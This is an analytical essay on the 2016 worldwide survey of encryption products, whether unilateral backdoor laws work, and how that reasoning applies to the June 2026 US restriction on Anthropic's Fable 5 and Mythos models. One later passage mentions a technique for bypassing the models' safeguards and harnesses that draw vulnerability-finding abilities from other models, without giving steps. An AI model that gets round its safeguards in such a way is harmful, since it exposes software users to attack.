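# Schneier's 2016 Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products and the Case Against Unilateral Controls on AI Models

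## Why the survey was made and what it counted

In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) listed all the encryption products they could find, 865 in total, of which 546 came from outside the United States. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, was then a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. Kathleen Seidel was an independent researcher, and Saranya Vijayakumar was a student at Harvard. They published the list on 11 February 2016, when American officials were pressing technology companies to keep a way into their customers' encrypted data. They concluded from it that one country could not achieve what those officials wanted by passing a law. Others have since applied the same reasoning to national restrictions on AI models.

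Encryption scrambles data using a mathematical procedure and a key, a string of digits without which unscrambling the data is impractical. An encryption product is hardware or software that does this for messages or stored data. A backdoor is a deliberate way for someone other than the user, here the police or an intelligence agency, to read the data. An export control requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person.

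A backdoor law requires a change to the product, while an export control limits who abroad may have it. Either is unilateral when other countries have no matching rule, and is less effective if the people it targets can get an equivalent product elsewhere. Researchers had already tried once to measure this weakness, during the 1990s dispute over export controls.

### Export controls in the 1990s and the first survey

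Until late 1996 the US State Department regulated strong encryption as a weapon. Products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the Munitions List, the government's register of military goods, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. American companies shipped export versions of their web browsers with keys limited to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many, and a 128-bit key has too many for anyone to search.

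The best-known clash over these rules concerned Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, an email encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released for free in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible unlicensed export and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. PGP showed how easily an American program could spread abroad. A survey could address the separate question of whether foreigners needed American programs at all.

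In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they filed plans to build in "key recovery", a means of retrieving a user's key that the authorities could use. The policy had been loosened somewhat but was still in place when *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University report, identified 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The report updated a database begun in 1993 and known as the TIS Survey, after the security company Trusted Information Systems. The previous edition, in December 1997, had 656 foreign products.

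Hoffman and colleagues also set out to identify foreign competitors and to look for evidence that the export rules were damaging American leadership. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed coalition that lobbied against the controls, helped fund the work. One example Hoffman and colleagues gave was Brokat, a German company that broke into internet banking because it could offer banks stronger encryption than the Netscape and Microsoft browsers available to them. Within about four years it had half the European market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American firms were mainly losing sales of the software around it.

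The 1999 survey could not show that export restrictions had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world, although Schneier and colleagues later credited it with doing so. Hoffman and colleagues counted the foreign products available under the controls, but they had no estimate of how widely foreigners would have used strong encryption without those controls, and they left the causes of the growth to later economic research. Officials interpreted the same market differently. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the Commerce Department acknowledged that more countries could now make sophisticated encryption, but said that most of them were friendly to the United States and that a core group of leading companies still supplied much of the world's cryptography.

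By then the US government had abandoned most of the restrictions. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export encryption to almost any non-government buyer after a technical review, and in October the administration removed the waiting period for the European Union and eight other countries. George Washington University's own page on the project, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, describes the survey as "arguably leading to changes". The survey can only have been one influence among several. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), like earlier historians, point to the end of the Cold War, commercial demand for security technology and the EU's decision in 2000 to abolish its internal controls on cryptography.

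### Foreign availability in US export law

Both surveys tried to measure what export law calls foreign availability. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 768.2 Foreign availability described*, this exists when the Secretary of Commerce determines that an item passes four tests. The item must be comparable in quality to the controlled American one, a country must actually be able to get it, it must come from a source outside the United States, and there must be enough of it to make the control ineffective.

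A finding of foreign availability can lead the government to drop a licence requirement. The president may keep the control on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to close off the alternative source.

This procedure has never applied to encryption. When President Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department in November 1996, his executive order stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not debate this in public or in court without exposing classified information. The Secretary could consider foreign products but did not have to. The exemption remains in the current regulations (eCFR, *§ 768.1 Introduction*). In 1999 a bill called the PROTECT Act would have allowed exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products offered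 the same strength, as a senator explained at a U.S. Senate hearing. It cleared the Commerce Committee and then stalled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

Congress returned to the general principle in 2018, acknowledging in a statement of policy now in the U.S. Code that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources "generally are less effective" in keeping those items from end users. It still allowed such controls, but only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests, and it described multilateral controls as the most effective kind.

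### From "going dark" to the San Bernardino order

Once exports were largely free, the dispute shifted to products sold at home. On 16 October 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, made the government's case in a speech at the Brookings Institution in Washington. In *Going Dark*, Comey (2014) used the title phrase for a gap between legal authority and technical ability. He said investigators had court orders to intercept messages or search devices but often could not read what they obtained. Apple had just begun to encrypt iPhones by default so that even it could not unlock them, and Google had said it would follow. Comey rejected the word "backdoor" and asked for a "front door", meaning access that was open, governed by law and built in at the design stage. A 1994 statute already required telephone carriers to build in wiretapping capability, but it did not cover most newer services.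 Comey wanted legislation to hold all communication services to the same standard.

Schneier announced the new survey in September 2015, at the start of what he called the Second Crypto War. He thought there might be so many foreign products that people could easily get round any one country's regulation, or the industry might have consolidated around a few products from a few countries, in which case regulation could work. "I honestly don't know the answer", he wrote. He first asked readers only for products made outside the United States, and later asked for American ones too.

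By 3 December, Schneier (2015) had posted a draft list of more than 400 products in *Worldwide Cryptographic Products Survey*, hoping it would show policymakers how much of the market lay beyond their control. The draft may well have persuaded him that much of it did, but he and his colleagues still finished the list knowing which conclusion they wanted it to support. Schneier also sat on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns against backdoors.

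The survey came out on 11 February 2016, so it was not a response to the court order Apple received five days later. In that order, a federal magistrate judge in California told Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, Apple had to disable the feature that erased the phone after ten wrong passcodes and lift the limit on guesses, if necessary by writing new software. Apple refused the same day. In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple called the software a backdoor and argued that criminals would still encrypt their data with readily available tools. On 28 March the government told the court that it had got into the phone without Apple, and the judge vacated the order the next day.

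### How the authors built the list

Schneier wanted products that could protect arbitrary data and messages, the kind an FBI director might claim help criminals communicate. He left out tools built for a narrow purpose, such as financial transactions, and tools that only verify identity or detect tampering. Readers of his blog and newsletter, who numbered more than 250,000, suggested products and then corrected the December draft, which produced about 600 entries. Schneier and his coauthors found the rest through Wikipedia comparison tables, lists kept by groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, web searches, the Android and Apple app stores, and GitHub, the main public site for sharing program code.

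The survey took most of its information from the products' own websites. It assigned each product to the country where the company had its headquarters or, for a volunteer project, the country from which someone managed it or gave a contact address. If neither was clear, it used the country where the product's internet domain was registered. It could not determine a country for about fifteen products.

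Schneier and colleagues call their total a lower bound. They were still adding entries at the last minute and were sure that they could find dozens more. The undercount doesn't weaken the claim that foreign alternatives exist, since every missing foreign product would strengthen it. But it could skew the estimate of the foreign share of the market, because the missing products could be American as easily as foreign, and the search had begun with a request for foreign ones only.

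### The figures

The 865 products came from 55 countries. The United States had the most, with 304, followed by Germany with 112, the United Kingdom with 54, Canada with 47, France with 41 and Sweden with 33. Twelve countries, including Tanzania, Estonia and Belize, had only one or a few each. Although the foreign products came from 54 countries, the five largest foreign producers accounted for 287 of the 546, or 53%.

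*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* describes the foreign share as two-thirds. The count is 546 of 865 products, or 63%. Excluding products without a country raises the share to 64%.

Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source, meaning anyone could read and copy their code. The foreign products included 104 for encrypting messages, 68 for email, 47 for files and 35 for voice calls, along with 61 virtual private networks (which encrypt a user's internet traffic on its way to a server). The other 231 included password managers, disk encryption, network hardware and code libraries for programmers.

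Some of the survey's entries are products only in a loose sense. Of the 21 Australian entries, five are libraries, which are tools for software developers that an ordinary criminal could not simply install and use. Another seven are variants sold by just two companies. Counting companies and projects instead of products avoids counting such variants separately, and the survey lists 587 of them, 374 of which are foreign.

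### How reliable the data are

The weakest part of the survey is its judgement of quality. Schneier and his colleagues found no reason to think foreign products were better or worse than American ones, but they based this on marketing material. They also gave some general reasons: cryptography is an international discipline, products everywhere use the same published algorithms, and designers outside the United States created two recent American encryption standards. But a product can use good algorithms and still be badly made, and Schneier's team itself noticed that smaller companies in every country tended to use their own secret algorithms.

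Hoffman and colleagues had gone a little further in 1999 by comparing quality. The laboratory that kept the database had bought some foreign products and downloaded many others, and it judged their average quality comparable to that of American products, with good and bad examples of each.

On the day the 2016 survey appeared, The Intercept pointed out that nobody could be sure which of the foreign products a government had already compromised. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA had for decades secretly owned Crypto AG, a cipher machine maker that appeared in the survey's Swiss list.

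The survey also has no figures on users, sales or market share. A single entry could be a hobby project or a service with millions of customers. The Worldwide Survey acknowledges that the most widely used products were American, but its data cannot show how much more widely they were used. This leaves half of Schneier's September question unanswered, because a few companies can dominate an industry that has hundreds of products.

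Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, though not enough to change the overall findings. Germany has 112 products in the main table and 113 in the discussion, the Netherlands has 19 or 20, and the number of products without a country is 15 or 16. The press release, *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries* (2016), gives 619 sellers, 412 of them foreign, in its opening paragraphs, but 587 and 374 further down. Schneier's blog post, *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (2016), repeats both pairs and gives "over 567" foreign products instead of 546.

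Readers' corrections that day exposed a difficulty in the method. The survey had listed OpenSSL, a code library that secures a large part of the web's traffic, as Australian. Steve Marquess, who worked on the project, replied that only its ancestor was Australian and that, of 15 active team members, four lived in Britain, three in the United States and one in Australia. The survey had also named zuluCrypt, from Tanzania, as one of three surviving copies of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program whose developers had abandoned it in 2014. zuluCrypt's author replied that he had written it from scratch and had only later made it able to open TrueCrypt files. Another reader checked the 25 Swiss entries and judged that ten of the companies were not Swiss or had dropped their product. Assigning a single country to software that people in several countries write together is partly arbitrary, so the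 counts in the country table are less precise than they appear.

### Fewer foreign products than in 1999

The 2016 survey counted about a third fewer foreign products than the first survey, which fits poorly with the idea that the world market keeps growing. Very few products appeared in both lists.

| | December 1997 | June 1999 | February 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 656 | 805 | 546 |
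| Foreign countries | 29 | 35 | 54 |
| US products | 963 | not recounted | 304 |
| Foreign companies or projects | 474 | 512 | 374 |

Schneier and colleagues attributed the turnover to the speed of change on the internet and the smaller total to internationalisation. In 1999 many products were available only by mail order. By 2016 anyone could download almost any program from anywhere, and they argued that the world therefore needed fewer products. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

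Differences in method probably explain part of the fall. Hoffman and colleagues added to a database that some of them had worked on between April 1993 and December 1997, and it covered chips, circuit boards, smart cards and fax encryption as well as programs. Schneier and colleagues started from scratch, worked for about five months and counted only general-purpose products. They also missed some large ones. A reader could not find the VPN software of Check Point, an Israeli company that the 1999 report had singled out as the world's leading seller of firewalls. The American count fell even more steeply than the foreign one, from 963 to 304, and the American industry is unlikely to have shrunk by two-thirds.

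If the fall was real, it counts somewhat against the thesis, since fewer products reaching more people is roughly what Schneier meant by consolidation. But the number of foreign countries rose from 35 to 54, which favours the thesis.

Schneier knew that the list contained errors and promised a version 1.1 "in a few weeks", but it does not seem to have appeared. In August 2026, the page where he and his colleagues had said they would post updates still had only the 11 February 2016 paper and its spreadsheet.

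## The argument that one country's backdoor law fails

Schneier and colleagues drew their policy conclusion in about a page. They did not number its steps, but the argument has four premises:

1. A national law binds only the products within its reach.
2. Adequate products exist beyond that reach.
3. The people the law is meant to catch will switch to those products.
4. The people who do not switch bear the cost.

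The law therefore misses its targets and harms everyone else. The survey supports the first two premises. Because it is a list of products, it cannot be used to determine whether criminals would switch or who would suffer.

### What a national law can reach

American law enforcement officials accepted the first premise. They told the House Encryption Working Group, a bipartisan panel from two House committees, that a mandate from Congress would apply only to companies in the United States, according to the group's *Encryption Working Group Year-End Report* (2016).

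Schneier and colleagues added that some products can move out of a law's reach, an ability they called jurisdictional agility. A project can keep copies of its source code in several countries, a service can spread its servers the same way, and a small company can re-incorporate where the laws are more favorable. Silent Circle, an encrypted communications company, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. After TrueCrypt's developers abandoned it that year, other programmers continued the code as VeraCrypt in France and CipherShed in Germany.

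Volunteer projects can move to another country more easily than companies can. Steve Marquess of OpenSSL commented on Schneier's blog post that hundreds of complete copies of the project's code existed around the world, and that losing its main servers in Germany and Sweden would be only a short-term setback. A company has staff, customers and bank accounts that courts can reach. A reader who checked the survey's Swiss entries found no Swiss national on Silent Circle's board and guessed that its address was a mail-forwarding service. If he was right, the company had changed its legal home without moving much else.

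A government can also regulate what people inside its borders buy or use, wherever the product comes from. In November 2015 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office proposed legislation that would effectively have ended the sale of phones that only the user could unlock. Such a law would cover a Finnish phone as well as an iPhone. Congress could also order Apple and Google to remove foreign encryption apps from their stores, where most people get their phone software. One of Schneier's readers suggested making it a crime to use or possess unauthorised encryption, so that prosecutors could charge a criminal over the software without proving the underlying offence.

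These measures weaken the first premise for physical devices and phone apps. They would work less well against programs that people download from a website onto a computer, especially the one-third of foreign products that are open source, because anyone can host a copy. A ban on use, which Schneier and his coauthors did not discuss, would in principle make foreign availability irrelevant. But the police would have to find out who was breaking it, and the ban would be much broader than the law Comey had asked for.

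Governments could instead extend a law's reach by acting together. The survey's country table gives a rough idea of how much that would achieve.

| Countries with matching backdoor laws | Products left outside |
|---|---|
| United States | 546 |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | 451 |
| United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 420 |

These figures exclude about fifteen products whose country is unknown. Schneier and colleagues thought Britain and France were the two countries most interested in requiring backdoors, and the five countries in the last row share intelligence. In 2015 Comey proposed a larger coalition, with a legal regime covering North America, Europe and China, according to O'Neill in *U.S. can't ban encryption because it's a global phenomenon, Harvard study finds*. Going by the same table, that would still leave roughly 100 to 120 products outside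 it, depending on whether Russia and Hong Kong joined. It would also need Germany and the Netherlands, which had publicly rejected backdoors and had about 130 products between them.

### One good product for each purpose

These totals matter less to the argument than whether good foreign products exist. Someone who wants to encrypt a hard drive needs only one program that works and that the law does not cover. The argument would be just as strong if foreigners made only 5% of the world's encryption products, as long as that 5% included a good one for each purpose. It would fail if every foreign product were bad, even if foreigners made 95% of the total. The two-thirds share that the press repeated therefore adds little to the argument, although a long list does make it more likely that at least one product is sound, and harder for governments to close off all of them.

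Users also have to find and recognise a secure product, and Crypto AG's customers could not tell that theirs was compromised. Open-source programs are safer in this respect because outsiders can inspect the code, although few criminals could do so themselves.

The argument is harder to make for messaging than for disk encryption. One person can encrypt a disk alone, but a messaging app is useful only if the other person has it too. A user's contacts might not use any of the foreign messaging products in the survey. Schneier and colleagues answered that a criminal could use a foreign product with accomplices and keep an American one for everyone else.

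Switching to a foreign app works for a closed group such as a terrorist cell or a smuggling ring, whose members can agree on which one to use. It works less well for someone who sells drugs to strangers or approaches children online. At a Senate hearing in December 2015, covered in BuzzFeed News' *The FBI Wants Tech Companies To Reconsider Their Stance On Encryption*, Senator Dianne Feinstein worried about a predator talking to her grandchildren through an encrypted PlayStation. An offender like that has to use whatever his victims use, so a backdoor in a popular service could expose him even if hundreds of foreign alternatives existed.

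### Whether criminals would switch

Comey's case depended heavily on people who would never look for a foreign product. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that encryption had gone from being available to "the sophisticated bad guy to being the default", and so now affected every criminal investigation. Inserra (2015), in *Argument for Giving Law Enforcement Special Access to Encrypted Systems Falls Short*, reported that officials also said they needed access to catch "sloppy and stupid terrorists". Schneier and his coauthors, by contrast, wrote that a backdoor was supposed to catch smart criminals, such as terrorists and organised crime.

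Manhattan District Attorney Cyrus Vance reported that the encryption in Apple's iOS 8 had blocked about 111 search warrants in a year, in cases that included murder, child sexual abuse and robbery. By November 2016 his office held 423 Apple phones and tablets that it could not open because of default encryption, according to The Washington Times (2016). These suspects had used a popular American product with its default settings. The figures do not show how many of the cases failed because prosecutors lacked the data.

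Pfefferkorn, in *James Comey's Default-Encryption Bogeyman*, doubted that encryption affected every investigation. Drug offences made up nearly a quarter of Manhattan arrests the previous year but were missing from Vance's list of crimes, which she conceded might be incomplete. Her objection weakens Comey's claim about "every" investigation, but it doesn't show whether the people whose phones Vance held would have switched.

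The defaults argument has some historical support. Strong encryption had been free to download for years before Apple turned it on by default in 2014. If investigators began to encounter it regularly only after that, as Comey said, most suspects had not bothered to get it. But no law then required a backdoor in their phones, and a public mandate would give suspects a much stronger reason to switch.

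Officials who work on these problems disagree about whether criminals would then switch services. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical specialists at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that they would not simply do so, even though the details of any access scheme would probably become public (summarised in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In 2019 the German prosecutor Markus Hartmann shared a stage with American officials who wanted a backdoor law, and MIT Technology Review quoted him as saying that criminals and terrorists "will simply just turn to different services". That year US Attorney General William Barr had cited a drug cartel that used WhatsApp, an American service, which shows that even organised criminals may use an ordinary app while it is secure. *Separating the Fact from Fiction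 (2019)* replied that such people would move to another service once it was no longer secure.

The best evidence of switching comes from encrypted-phone networks whose customers were largely criminals. EncroChat had about 60,000 users when it closed in June 2020, and Sky ECC had about 170,000 when police moved against it in March 2021. ANOM, with about 12,000 devices, turned out in June 2021 to be an FBI operation. Customers paid for special phones and subscriptions even though free messaging apps were available and the United States had no backdoor law. That supports the claim that organised criminals will go to some trouble to find products they trust.

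However, police read messages from all three networks and made thousands of arrests. The customers had left mainstream products but were still within reach of the police, and gathering on a few specialised services made them a more attractive target. ANOM's customers had switched to a product that was worse for them than their old one. These cases also support Schneier's side, because police succeeded without requiring a backdoor in everyone's phone. They provide little evidence about the ordinary suspects in Vance's cases, who are the subject of the defaults argument.

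Schneier and his coauthors conceded that a backdoor would catch criminals "too stupid" to realise it was there or "too lazy to switch". They added that such people would make other mistakes and be "catchable anyway". Both halves of this reply matter. Suppose that a share *s* of a law's targets would switch to a product the police cannot read, and that the police would have caught a share *c* of the rest by other means. The additional share of targets that the law catches is then at most

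(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*).

For illustration, if half of criminals would switch (*s* = 0.5) and the police would have caught 80% of the others anyway (*c* = 0.8), the law would help catch at most another 10% of the total. The survey's argument works only if *s* is close to 1 for careful criminals and *c* is close to 1 for careless ones. Neither the survey nor the FBI had measured these values.

The survey supports fairly well the claim that a national backdoor law fails against determined criminals, at least for closed groups, but this is different from the claim that such a law has no effect. Korolov (2016), in *Study Finds That Anti-Crypto Laws Won't Work on an International Stage*, reported Schneier as saying that local regulations could not have any effect on encryption technology. The survey's concession about careless criminals contradicts that claim if it means the police would gain nothing.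 Comey did not promise complete success. When Senator Mike Lee asked him at the December 2015 hearing whether sophisticated criminals would use foreign products, he replied that there was "no way to solve this entire problem", BuzzFeed News reported. A partial gain could still justify a law if its drawbacks were small enough.

### Who bears the cost

*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by Harold Abelson and other computer scientists, is the standard account of how backdoors weaken security. The House Encryption Working Group cited it for the view that there is no practical way to give the police access to encrypted data without also weakening protection against hackers and spies. One reason is that police access can conflict with forward secrecy, in which a program makes a new key for each exchange and then destroys it. Someone who breaks in today cannot read yesterday's messages, because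 the keys no longer exist. If the police must be able to read old messages, somebody has to keep a way of recovering them, which a thief could also try to find.

The United States has since had an example of this risk. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks, including the systems carriers kept for court-ordered wiretaps under a 1994 law known as CALEA. The FBI itself recommended that people use encrypted messaging apps, which prompted a discussion on a Lawfare podcast. There, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the breach the "CALEA disaster" and said it had helped soften his view. He had also come to think that lawful hacking, in which police exploit existing flaws in a device, was a better alternative than he once believed.

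Companies told the House group that a backdoor law would also hurt them commercially, because customers would move to foreign products, and that some large firms might leave the country. *546 Reasons Why America Should Reject Encryption 'Backdoors'* (Hackett, 2016) presented the survey mainly as an economic case against such a law. The survey itself contains little evidence of commercial harm. Foreign sellers rarely mentioned possible American spying in their marketing, even though Edward Snowden had exposed its extent in 2013. Schneier and colleagues expected them to start doing so if Congress passed a backdoor law.

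Defenders of access reply that the public already accepts comparable intrusions. A British government spokesperson, quoted by Martin, pointed out that a judge can authorise a search of a home, a parcel or a car. The comparison leaves out the main technical worry that a backdoor weakens security for every user, whereas a warrant to search one house does not make other houses less secure. But the added risk depends on how well people's data was protected before, and in Britain most iCloud users were already storing data that Apple could unlock.

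### Britain's demand to Apple

In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to make data in its iCloud storage service available on request, including that of users outside Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice requires a company to keep the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The company may not reveal the notice without permission.

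The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's own devices. Under the standard setting, Apple holds many of those keys and can respond to a warrant. After the *Washington Post* revealed the notice in February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. It left the setting available everywhere else and did not build a backdoor. Apple said the change would not affect 15 categories of iCloud data that it encrypts end to end by default.

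American officials objected strongly. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the British government had issued a new order in September that was limited to British users. Apple's first legal challenge ended because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

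On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers, rejected the government's claim that merely confirming a notice would damage national security. In their judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) did not rule on whether the notice was lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. New British users still cannot turn the setting on. Those who already had it will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline by the day of the ruling, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice (2026)*.

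The dispute complicates the first premise. Britain could put pressure on Apple, an American company, because Apple does business there, so a national law can affect a foreign product sold in that country. But the effect was limited to Britain, where Apple withdrew the feature while keeping it for users elsewhere. A small foreign project with no staff or sales in Britain would have had less reason to respond.

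The dispute also tests the assumption that people who might switch products know about the backdoor. Schneier and his coauthors wrote that criminals would switch if Apple's weaknesses "become known". A secret order might prevent them from finding out, but this one leaked within weeks. Anyone in Britain who wanted stronger protection could then encrypt files with another program before uploading them, or stop using iCloud. Users who did neither lost access to a safer setting. No public evidence shows how many investigations the order has helped, so the dispute supports the fourth premise better than it supports the claim that the law misses its targets.

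### The survey in Congress

Lee had raised the switching argument in Congress before the survey came out, when questioning Comey. Ten members of the House Encryption Working Group signed its report on 20 December 2016, after six months of meetings with police, intelligence agencies, companies and academics. They cited the survey once, in a footnote to the statement that encryption is free, widely available and often open source.

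The signatories concluded that Congress "cannot stop bad actors" from adopting encryption and that any measure weakening it "works against the national interest". These conclusions are close to Schneier's, but a single footnote is weak evidence that his survey led to them. The footnote supported a point about availability that the police had not contested. The signatories also took the defaults problem seriously. Local police had shown them how encryption hampered investigations of even the most common crimes, and some agencies told them that hacking into devices took too much time and money to be a general substitute. The signatories recommended that Congress look at better use of metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when), a legal framework for police hacking, and more technical help for local forces.

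## How the argument has been applied to AI models

Writers on AI policy often argue that one country's restrictions on models will fail because people can get similar ones elsewhere. None of them seems to cite the 2016 survey for this. Most cite the export controls of the 1990s, particularly their failure to keep PGP inside the United States. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, cites PGP and concludes that "you can't create export controls on mathematics". Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT* is closer to the survey because it also mentions the growing supply of foreign encryption.

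The PGP precedent is about copying, while Schneier and colleagues counted foreign-made alternatives. Both arguments can apply to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet, so users have no file to copy. They can train another model on its answers (distillation), but otherwise anyone who loses access needs a rival model of similar quality.

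### Three ways to restrict a model

| Control | Example | How alternatives affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing foreign access to a hosted model | US order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | A comparable model from any company outside the order weakens it |
| Restricting the publication or export of weights | US rule on some unpublished weights, January 2025 | Comparable weights published abroad weaken it |
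| Restricting domestic use of foreign open-weight models | US bans on government purchases, 2026 | Foreign models are the target; good domestic ones make the rule easier to obey |

A count like Schneier's would bear directly on the first two controls, which are export controls. For a restriction on domestic use, a long list of foreign models would instead show how much the rule covers, and the restriction's success would depend on whether the authorities could detect people breaking it.

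### Published weights and the diffusion rule

In early 2024 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on the risks of AI models with open weights and how to address them. Castro (2024) responded in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* by comparing controls on these models to earlier controls on encryption. Daniel Castro was director of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He wrote that officials had come to see encryption controls as impractical because limits on lawful distribution "had no impact on bad actors getting access to the technology". He also thought the controls were counterproductive because they hurt American users and businesses. He expected AI controls to have the same problems, arguing that the government could do little about open models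 released abroad and that if it restricted American ones, China and other countries would fill the gap.

Castro's only source on the encryption dispute was his own 2020 report. His claim of "no impact" goes further than either encryption survey could support. He also did not name a foreign model that could replace the American ones.

On 30 July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), recommended against immediate restrictions on open weights. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence of the risks and benefits of open weights, and to consider restrictions if the evidence warranted them. This was a narrower position than Castro's. NTIA's willingness to consider restrictions later suggests it had not ruled out that they could work.

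In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration did restrict some unpublished weights by issuing the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), this was the first export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It also sorted countries into three tiers for access to American technology, with eighteen close allies at the top and countries under arms embargoes at the bottom.

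The rule exempted published weights, as the LessWrong post *The Open-Weight Paradox* pointed out. The exemption avoided a control that would have been very hard to enforce, because an American licence requirement cannot stop someone abroad from downloading a file already on foreign servers. But it also let developers take a model out of the rule's reach by publishing its weights. Nobody found out whether this mattered in practice, because the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

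### The June 2026 directive

The underlying legal powers remained, and in June 2026 the administration used them against Anthropic, an American AI company. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Only about 150 vetted companies and government organisations had access before the ban, according to *From PGP to Mythos*. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards.

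Three days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. It also feared misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's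 advanced AI models*. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, someone had used the technique to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company said no developer could currently make safeguards perfect, so applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

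Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but its point about the availability of other models was a serious one. Unlike the foreign encryption products in Schneier's survey, though, OpenAI's models were within the reach of American law, so the government could have removed those alternatives by restricting them too. It went some way towards this later in June, when OpenAI limited its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

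On 26 June the Commerce Department began to relax the controls, allowing more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

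The government shut off a hosted model within a day, which it could not have done to a published encryption program. The shutdown also harmed many people who were not its targets. American customers lost access along with foreigners, and businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president said European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The controls lasted only eighteen days, too short to tell whether foreign users would have moved permanently to other models. It is also unclear whether the controls stopped any attacker.

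### Schneier's argument about delay

On 16 June The Guardian published a response that AInauten's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* credits to Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. Schneier reposted it on his blog three days later as *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*. Schneier and Sanders argued that the government was wrong to focus on one model, because capabilities were rising across the industry.

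Part of Schneier and Sanders's case concerned the "harness", the ordinary software that gives a model tools and steers it through a task. After Anthropic announced Mythos, other programmers built harnesses that got similar results from other models. A Prague company had used a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few Anthropic security capabilities that outsiders could verify. Schneier and Sanders thought people should assume that other leading models were at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind. In their view, a ban would at best "delay the problem for a short while".

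They thought such a delay might be useful if countries used it to agree on a response, but saw no institution able to organise one. In the meantime they wanted public funding for open models and for harnesses that balanced capability with safety.

The argument resembles Schneier's from 2016, but its conclusion about effectiveness is weaker. The 2016 survey listed alternatives that already existed, so a criminal could have switched to one the day a backdoor law took effect. In 2026 Schneier was mostly predicting alternatives, based on a general trend and a few demonstrations. If he was right, a ban could work until they arrived. Even a few months could be valuable if defenders used them to fix flaws that the restricted model had found. The June directive did not test his estimate, because the government lifted it long before a few months had passed.

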